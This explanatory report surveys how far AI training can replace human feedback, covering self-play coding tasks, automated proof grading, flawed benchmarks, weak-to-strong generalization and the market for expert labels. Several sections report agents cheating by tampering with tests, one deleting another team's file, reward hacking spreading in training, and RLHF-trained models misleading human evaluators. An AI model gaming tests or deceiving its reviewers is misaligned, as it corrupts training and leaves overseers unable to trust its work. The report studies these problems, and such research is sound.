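Training a model on tasks it set itself worked about as well as training it on thousands of curated problems, and much better for the model with the most prior knowledge of code. A large curated set still had a small advantage for the general model. The comparison doesn't show the marginal value of curated problems, meaning how much they would add for a model that also sets its own tasks.

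Larger models gained more from training on tasks they set themselves. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off while the others kept improving. These results support the view that strong agents stop needing human feedback, at least where a computer can check the answer by running it, though all three models are very small by current standards.

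Python checks only the result. While solving one task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight, even if people don't have to write their tasks.

### When the model marks its own answers

Without a reference answer or a program to check a model's work, training can reward the model for matching its own most common answer or for being confident. Majority voting can work because the most common answer is often better than a typical attempt. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with a majority vote among 16 attempts. Training the model towards its majority answers could therefore teach it to get more questions right the first time.

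The gain has a limit, because the vote adds no information from outside the model. Suppose six of 16 attempts at a question answer 12, five answer 15, and the rest are scattered. If the right answer is 15, training on the vote makes the wrong answer more common, and the next vote will be more decisive. Once every attempt agrees, all the advantages are zero and learning stops, whether the answer is right or wrong. Rewards for confidence can fail in the same way, as they did in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*

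As with AI preference labels, a human check is valuable here only if it contradicts the vote. When the vote is right 86.7% of the time, a laboratory would have to check seven or eight questions on average to correct one answer.

### How experts handed over the grading of proofs

Guo and colleagues left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A final answer can also be right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a model to grade proofs and measured how far it could replace mathematicians.

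They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A second model, the verifier, learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

so predicting 0.5 for a proof that the expert scored 0 earned half the reward.

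The verifier could still earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low score for faults that didn't exist. Experts therefore graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and those grades were used to train a meta-verifier to judge whether each fault was real and justified the score. The verifier's reward then also depended on the meta-verifier's judgement. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

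The verifier then supplied the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and the accuracy of its assessment determined 24% of the reward. A worthless proof received 0.24 if the assessment described its faults accurately and nothing if the assessment rated the proof perfect.

As the proofs improved, their remaining mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier write several criticisms of each proof to help the experts, and noticed two facts that let them automate the labelling:

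- Reading a flawed proof more times makes it more likely that the verifier finds a real fault.
- Confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and a model learns to do it from fewer examples.

Suppose the verifier finds a certain fault in a proof in 20% of its readings. At least one of 16 independent readings will then find it 97% of the time. But if the verifier also reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its readings of a correct proof, 16 readings will produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time, so extra readings help only if the meta-verifier can reject the false alarms.

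For each proof, the program collected many criticisms and had the meta-verifier assess each reported fault several times. If majority votes confirmed enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof received the score those criticisms gave it. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

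The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier used to train the model.

The system learned from the experts' early labels what counts as a rigorous proof and as a genuine fault. Models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors. Each early label was valuable because it improved a verifier that then graded many other proofs. By the last two rounds, another ordinary expert label added little, but the laboratory still needed a few to confirm that the automatic labels were sound.

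This is also encouraging for frontier laboratories, which lack a stronger judge. The proof-writing model started as a copy of the verifier, and reading each proof repeatedly substituted for a stronger judge. This required more computing. In the search for the hardest proofs, the model began with 64 attempts at each problem and read each attempt 64 times.

But repeating the check won't reveal a fault that the verifier misses every time. The program would label a proof with such a fault correct and train the model to write more like it. These faults seem to have been rare in contest mathematics, where the mathematicians' grades confirmed the results. They are more likely in work where experts disagree about what counts as a fault.

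### The human work behind an automatic check

All three systems used human work, although little of it counts as human feedback as defined here.

| System | What people supplied | What they no longer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Most of more than 80,000 questions, with answers or tests | Write solutions or mark 5.3 million attempts |
| Absolute Zero | Three types of task, one trivial example program, instructions and a list of forbidden software packages | Write problems or answers |
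| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 17,503 problems, a grading scale, and scores for proofs and criticisms | Label new proofs in the last two rounds |

People wrote most of the contest problems for human contestants, so DeepSeek didn't have to hire anyone to write them. For some programming problems whose tests were not public, a model wrote candidate tests. Guo and colleagues threw out any test that rejected a correct human solution, and kept those that exposed errors in contestants' incorrect solutions.

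Software written for ordinary use is harder to turn into a fair test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks, each with tests that the agent can't see. To create it, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews in all. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 tasks from the set that an older model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138.

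| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task required a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests would run only if the solution included a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. An agent that solved the problem correctly would still fail unless it remembered that name from the original code. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could recall the human solution or details of the instructions for at least some tasks.

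The 59.4% comes from tasks that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and flawed tests could explain many of them. They would have mattered much less for an agent that failed 250 tasks. So as agents get stronger, each faulty test matters more, and an hour spent finding one becomes more valuable.

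These tests were used for evaluation, but similar ones can serve as rewards in training. R1's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from the same kind of source. A faulty test used as a reward would penalise correct work thousands of times before anyone noticed the fault.

AI can do part of the auditing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compared two audits of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, one by engineers and one by AI agents whose findings a researcher reviewed. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. The agents and the researcher found 200 of these broken, and the engineers found 249. The biggest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests are especially harmful in training because an unfinished solution earns the full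 reward.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed about a third of the broken ones. The engineers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, so neither group could have found faults in the other 445.

### Rubrics for work without a right answer

Most office work has no test that a program can run. A program can confirm that an agent sent an email, but not that it chose the right recipient or attached the right file. A rubric lists such requirements as weighted criteria. A judging model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the tenant's rubric gives a weight of 3 to stating the repayment deadline, 2 to including the written demand and 5 to inventing no laws, an answer that omits only the written demand earns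 0.8.

These rubrics can require a lot of expert work. In *AI 数据公司凶猛*, a report on the companies that sell training data, Huang and Wang (2026) write that experts divide some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and others into more than 100. One company, UniPat, has turned the judgement of doctors, lawyers and financial experts into 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each, or roughly 70,000 in total.

Some of these criteria will stop being useful as the agent improves. If all 16 attempts meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and can't help the agent tell a better answer from a worse one. An expert can provide a new signal by adding a requirement that the agent usually misses.

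A rubric transfers better when its criteria are more general. The three-level scale for proofs applies to both algebra and geometry because they share the same standard of rigour. Using this scale, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat two leading models of 2025 in all five areas of mathematics tested, although its own verifier did the grading. More specific criteria, such as the deadline for returning a deposit, are useless for grading a will. Training on many such rubrics might still teach an agent to look up deadlines, but the laboratory would need to test it on cases with new rubrics to find out.

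The skills that agents learn from exact checks also transfer unevenly. Absolute Zero's coding tasks raised its two main models' average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, whereas R1's practice on checkable problems did little to improve its chat answers. This is probably because coding and mathematics require similar reasoning, while a good chat answer also depends on tone and on what the user wants. Rubrics can cover some of these qualities, but a model still decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and an agent can learn to fool it. Human checks of that model's decisions should therefore stay useful longer than human checks of mathematics answers.

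### Solved benchmarks and agents that cheat

By late 2026, strong models scored near the maximum on most mathematics benchmarks with checkable answers. Shao and colleagues note that models went from poor to near-perfect scores on AIME within a year. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated in September 2026. Another human-checked answer to such a problem adds almost nothing to the best agents' training, since nearly all their attempts are already right.

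Agents still differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the rate can differ widely even between one company's models.

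At a cheating rate of 62.8%, a reviewer who reads runs at random will find a cheat every 1.6 runs on average, compared with every 125 runs at a rate of 0.8%. If each review costs $10, finding a cheat costs about $16 at the higher rate and $1,250 at the lower one.

AI can narrow the search for cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that an AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases on programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. Less obvious cases need more care, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows. METR first inspected only runs with suspiciously high scores. When its staff read every run on the same tasks, they found far more cheating, because many of the attempts had failed. A laboratory that investigates only high scores will therefore miss an agent that tries to cheat but has not yet learned to do it successfully.

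Even a rare cheat can spread quickly in training. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a very hard task passes by tampering with the test, and the other 15 fail without cheating. The cheat's advantage is 3.87, almost four times that of a right answer when half the group succeeds. The risk is greatest on tasks the agent can't yet solve, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The harm may also extend beyond the task itself. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

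When an agent cheats on a test, an engineer's time is usually better spent repairing the test than correcting the reward for that attempt. Correcting the reward removes only one bad example, but the repair stops every later attempt from cheating in the same way. The engineer has to recognise the cheat first, though, and Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

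## What human judgement is worth when the agent is the better judge

If an engineer doesn't recognise that an agent has cheated, they will mark the work as good, and training will then make the cheating more common. Honest mistakes are reinforced in the same way once an agent understands a task better than the person checking it. An oncologist who overlooks a flaw in the agent's treatment plan charges the usual fee for a wrong label. Whether such labels are worth buying depends on what a strong agent can learn from a supervisor who is often wrong.

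### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the person's place. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave the highest score they could expect from it. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

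share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the 30-point gap, while one that copied every supervisor mistake would score 60% and recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

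| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
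| Predicting which answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training without labels |

The last task took its human preference labels from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. At a 10% recovery rate, the student in the example would reach only 63%. Even with a far more capable student, a weak model's predictions of what people prefer were therefore a poor substitute for people's own choices. This may be because a large model has learned from its training text what makes a film review favourable, but not what OpenAI's labellers look for in an answer.

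On the language tasks, the supervisor's labels seem mainly to have shown the student which task to do. The reward for confidence let the student depart from labels that conflicted with its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the largest models, putting five labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as training on a whole dataset for many of the tasks. Using five of the supervisor's imperfect labels did at least as well as ordinary training on many of them. After the first few labels, then, another from a weaker judge added little.

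More labels from a weak supervisor could even do harm. A student with unlimited labels and ordinary training would eventually learn to predict its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the labels once. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about five percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language tasks. But they could find that point only by checking against correct labels, so a small set of trusted labels would have been worth more than a larger set of weak ones.

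A strong agent may have more trouble learning from people than from a small model. Because it was trained on human writing, it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Its training also included many good human answers to tasks like these, which may make its knowledge unusually easy to bring out, but no such answers exist for work beyond human ability.

Later theory explains part of the pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. A laboratory could then estimate the gain without any correct labels, though it would have to trust the assumptions. The paper traces the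 limits to training for too long and to the teacher's accuracy and calibration. A calibrated teacher who claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. This suggests asking human labellers how sure they are, because a wrong label does less damage if the labeller accurately reported being unsure.

Recent methods can train a model without the weaker supervisor. One model trained on its own labels guessed bloggers' gender better than people did, but these methods were unreliable on harder datasets. A few trusted labels from the real task are therefore still valuable, if somebody can supply them.

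### When training makes people worse judges

The small model's ability stayed the same while its student learned. But a human judge's accuracy can fall, because an agent trained for approval may learn to make its wrong answers look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 45 evaluators. Thirty-five had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. All earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts on models before and after RLHF. In the table, "general" means a reward model trained on ordinary chat preferences, and "specific" means one trained on judgements of this task.

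| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, so training on their verdicts would have pushed the agent towards wrong answers. The decline on programs was smaller, but if the evaluators' mistakes were independent and equally common on good and bad programs, the laboratory would still need roughly 20 times as many evaluators to be equally sure of a majority verdict. Their mistakes were probably not independent, since the same program could fool all of them.

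The size of this effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training program had cut each passage short. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The agent therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

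Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the other two versions.

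So the percentages in the table are probably too high for ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and the faulty set-up shows that it is greatest when the agent can't do the task and the reward can't detect the failure. A frontier agent is in much the same position when it attempts work beyond its own ability and its reviewers'. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on correctness itself misled people far less often, which is a reason to spend on a better check rather than on more reviewers.

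### When experts disagree

Two careful experts with plenty of time may still label the same item differently. If one has made a mistake, a laboratory can collect more labels and average them. But if they want different things, averaging produces a compromise that neither may support.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on the scales, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness.

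The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. It was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. By the usual convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. If r is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the figure from 0.27 to about 0.53. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take nine psychiatrists per answer. For the quality with the least agreement, it would take 32.

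That quality was "boundaries", the researchers' term for how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits. On a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement on boundaries was −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both could see whether an answer contained the reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one. Adding another psychiatrist would make the average score more stable but wouldn't settle whether the reminder was necessary.

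Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews support this for disagreement about boundaries, but the ratings can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is error, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. A laboratory could measure this error cheaply by asking each psychiatrist to rate a tenth of the answers again and comparing the two scores.

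Some of the disagreement was also a difference in strictness. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. A psychiatrist who always scores half a point lower than another still puts any two answers in the same order, so preference labels would remove this difference, but not disagreement about what matters. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were closely correlated, at 0.90, while another's were almost unrelated, at 0.05.

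The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where their scores were an average of 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. How much danger someone is in is a question of fact, and one of the psychiatrists put their profession's accuracy at predicting suicide risk at only 54%. A model that predicted it better would make that part of an expert's judgement redundant. But how readily an assistant should urge someone to get emergency help at a given level of risk is a question of values. People would still have to decide whether it is worse to urge help that isn't needed or to fail to urge help that is.

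### Giving the judge an AI critic

When the disagreement is about facts, AI can help the expert instead of replacing them. A model can search for possible faults and leave the expert to confirm which are real, as with DeepSeek's proofs.

Suppose a reviewer working alone notices 30% of the serious faults in treatment plans, but recognises 90% of those that an AI critic points out. If the critic finds 80% of the faults, the reviewer catches 72% with its help and another 6% alone, or 78% in all. If one plan in ten has a serious fault and a review costs $100, the critic makes human review better value by cutting the cost of catching each fault from about $3,300 to about $1,300.

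There is some evidence that AI critiques help people give better feedback. Human labels improved the Skywork reward model far more when the labellers had AI assistants, and DeepSeek's verifier learned from experts who worked with a model's critiques. Neither project isolated the effect of the critiques, because Skywork's labellers could also search the web and DeepSeek had no comparison group of experts working without critiques.

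Wen and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote critiques or tests for human judges, broke tasks into parts or debated each other, but note that most of these studies didn't test the help on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that survive training on human approval. A critic model with the same weaknesses as the agent would find few of them. If it found only 20% of the faults in the example, the reviewer would catch 42%, and each fault caught would cost about $2,400. The reviewer would also have to reject the critic's false alarms. In the two oversight studies from 2025, special assistance helped no more than letting people use the model freely.

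### How far AI judgements stretch gold labels

A short calculation gives the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for evaluation, n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is again the correlation between the AI scores and the gold scores.

Let s be 1 if the gold label marks an answer right and 0 if it marks the answer wrong, and let t be the AI judge's score for the same answer. With unlimited AI judgements, the laboratory knows the judge's average score, m, exactly. It can estimate the agent's accuracy by averaging the following quantity over the n answers with gold labels:

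s − λ(t − m)

If the AI judge scores these n answers higher than usual, the sample probably contains more right answers than usual, and the second term corrects for that. The correction averages out to zero over many samples, so it introduces no bias. The variance of the estimate is

[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, t) + λ² Var(t)] / n

which is smallest when λ = Cov(s, t)/Var(t). Substituting that value gives

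Var(s)(1 − ρ²) / n

Without the AI judge, the variance would be Var(s)/n. Correcting the estimate with the AI judgements reduces the variance as much as increasing the number of labels from n to n/(1 − ρ²) would. Dorner and colleagues also show that no other unbiased method does better when the scores are either right or wrong and the laboratory picks the answers at random.

With 1,000 gold labels and a correlation of 0.5, the laboratory gets the precision it would get from about 1,333 gold labels alone (1,000/0.75). At $10 a label, the AI judgements have saved it about $3,300, and adding another million of them would not increase that saving.

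The limit of 2n applies when the judge is no more accurate than the agent. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The judge must then make at least 100 mistakes too. If it catches all 100 wrong answers, its mistakes must all be false alarms, so at least 100 right answers are marked wrong as well. If it catches only 60, it has missed 40 and must raise at least 60 false alarms. Either way, no more than half the answers it marks wrong are wrong.

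Call that share π and the agent's error rate f. If the judge marks wrong answers down more often than right ones, the correlation for a given π is highest when it catches every wrong answer, and then

ρ² = (π − f) / (1 − f)

Since π is at most one half, ρ² can't exceed one half either, and 1,000 gold labels can't be worth more than 2,000. In the example, a judge that catches all 100 wrong answers and raises 100 false alarms has a ρ² of 0.44, which makes 1,000 labels worth 1,800. A judge that catches 50 and raises 50 false alarms makes them worth only about 1,250. Both judges agree with the gold labels 90% of the time, so a high rate of agreement is a poor guide to how many human labels a judge can save.

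In tests on two popular benchmarks, the gain was often well below the limit. With right-or-wrong scores, it exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead increased the gain, but it stayed below two for the strongest models.

A better judge raises the limit. The limit is 4n if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, and 20n if it makes a tenth as many. A judge can be better than the agent when a large model judges a small one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Choosing which answers to label, instead of picking them at random, can also save some labels.

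The theorem applies to estimating an agent's average score, not to the value of labels in training. It also assumes the gold label is correct. If an agent is right 98% of the time and the experts who check it make independent mistakes on 5% of its answers, they will mark about 6.8% of the answers wrong, and nearly three quarters of those answers will actually be right. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of the agent's accuracy more precise, but it would be centred on 93.2% instead of 98%.

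Dorner and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to human judges. If the majority of a group of crowdworkers is less accurate than the agent, their labels can at most double the value of a set of gold labels. A person's judgement of correctness is therefore worth as much as a gold label only while the person is more reliable than the agent. After that, the laboratory needs something better to check against, such as the result of an experiment.

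### When a model chooses the experiments

Deciding which experiment to run looks like the sort of judgement that people would keep longest, since it depends on experience that researchers struggle to put into words. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well models and people make these decisions on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and predicting human preferences. They scored each choice by its outcome rather than by expert approval.

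The model or person being tested described an experiment, and a coding agent ran it on a single GPU and reported the results. They repeated this until they had used 40 GPU hours. Everyone had the same coding agent, so being a better programmer gave no advantage. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, and the researchers compared models against the best human attempt at each task. If the best expert took 20 GPU hours to reach a score and a model took 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

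Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which don't account for how much computing they used, have doubled relative to the expert standard only every 14.6 months.

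The comparison was demanding for the models, because each model's average over six attempts per task had to match the best of several experts. The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours to study the field beforehand. The result is good evidence that models can take over judgement about experiments, at least when an experiment takes hours and returns a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify, so the result may not extend to research whose value takes years to become clear.

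The experts also designed experiments and interpreted results without AI help, so the study compares a person with a model and doesn't measure what a person would add to one. An expert who reviewed Opus 5.5's plans might earn their fee by stopping one wasteful experiment, or might only slow the model down. A laboratory would need to test the two together to measure what the expert adds.

People still decided what counted as success. They spent an average of 30 hours on each task, writing its instructions, rules and scoring code, and then trying to break it. They also checked by hand every submission that an AI auditor flagged for breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing an interesting problem as part of good research judgement, but TasteVal doesn't test this because it gives everyone the problem.

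Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing it, with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers have compared. Other researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. But because TASTE scores a model by its agreement with people, it can't show that the model has become the better judge. If the researchers picked the more fruitful proposal in 80% of pairs, a model that always picked it would score 80% and would have to copy the researchers' mistakes to reach 100%.

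### Which judgements keep their value

Human assessments of correctness lose value as agents improve, soonest where a test or experiment can give the answer instead, as in TasteVal. Where no such check exists, they can lose value even though nothing replaces them, because reviewers who can't follow the work can't help.

Statements of what people want don't lose value in the same way. A more capable agent may predict these statements better, which makes the easy questions redundant, but it doesn't become a better authority on what people want than they are. It also can't infer their goals from their behaviour without assuming something about how they choose. The poor results on preferences in Burns and colleagues' experiment fit this distinction, although the experiment used GPT-4, which was far less capable than current models.

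Most labels that laboratories buy mix predictions about outcomes with preferences among them. Suppose an agent proposes one treatment with a 60% chance of remission and six months of nausea, and another with a 55% chance and no nausea. The oncologist prefers the second, and the label records that choice without the reason for it. The oncologist may doubt the 60% figure, in which case the agent learns something false from the label if its own estimate is the better one. Or the oncologist may accept the figure but know that patients like this one would rather avoid the nausea, in which case the label is worth its price.

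A laboratory can separate predictions from preferences by asking about each one directly. It can ask the oncologist for the chance of remission and compare the answer with results from past patients, and it can ask patients which treatment they would choose if the figures for both were right. Once the agent's estimates are more accurate than the oncologist's, the laboratory can stop giving the oncologist's any weight in training without affecting what the agent learns from the patients. The separation isn't perfect, because patients choose based on what they are told, and an agent trained for their approval may learn to describe the treatments misleadingly, so somebody still has to check that the figures patients see are true.

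## What laboratories pay people for, and what each view tells them to buy

Laboratories don't publish what they pay people for feedback. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies that recruit experts for them, and much of that reached the press through leaked documents or unnamed insiders.

The best-documented of these companies is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that hires professionals to train and test AI models. According to company financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than the implied total of roughly $361 million for all of 2025. About 91% of its revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, and its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

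Gross revenue includes the experts' pay. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors, or roughly $410 million of the half-year total, according to Qiezi's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (2026). At that ratio, a laboratory pays about $600 for an hour of work that earns the expert $400.

Other vendors have also grown quickly. Surge AI, which began by selling human ratings of chatbot answers, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes interview that Huang and Wang cite. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* puts the annualized revenue of Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training, at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026. Snorkel AI, which started with annotation software, now also supplies human data.

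Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors. The six largest are widely reported to spend $500 million a year, a figure that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces to Forbes. Forbes got the number third-hand, from two data entrepreneurs who had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese labs supplied about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, which can't be more than about $12 million. Another vendor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. If the $500 million figure is right, most of it must go to vendors other than these two.

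Nobody has a reliable total for the whole market. *Feeding the machine*, a late-2025 article in The Verge, cites a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for that year, mostly from about five buyers. The known vendor figures add up to only about $3.7 billion: the $2 billion that Scale AI, another large vendor, reportedly expected in 2025, Surge's 2024 revenue, Mercor's $361 million, and Handshake's annual rate of $150 million in November 2025. Surge may have grown a lot in 2025, but the remaining $6 billion would have to come mainly from smaller vendors and the laboratories' own data teams. Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to grow by 58% a year from $10 billion in 2025.

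### Human data compared with computing

The claim that human data costs more than computing comes mainly from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the reported computing cost of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and found that the data cost 3.1 times as much.

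However, Zhu and Kang's footnotes explain that they counted only the computing for each model's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, AI-made data and other research. If the other developers divided their computing in the same way, human data cost about 0.3 times as much as all the computing used to develop the models. The revenue figures are uncertain too. Zhu and Kang cite $870 million for Scale in 2024, while SemiAnalysis puts it above $1.4 billion. Some of Scale's sales were also unrelated to language models.

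Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024. That can't be the growth in total spending, because Scale and Surge alone earned about $2.1 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 88 would leave only $24 million for 2023. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the 88-fold growth to Mercor, which started from almost nothing, so they probably averaged the companies' growth rates.

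Their two case studies depend on an assumed price. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using $500,000 of computing. MiniMax didn't say what it paid for the examples. At the assumed price of $100 each, they would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 an example. Many problems with known answers cost less than that because somebody else has already written them.

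In more recent figures, spending on human data looks small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. OpenAI's projected computing budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but Barber and Denain still expect computing to cost far more than environments.

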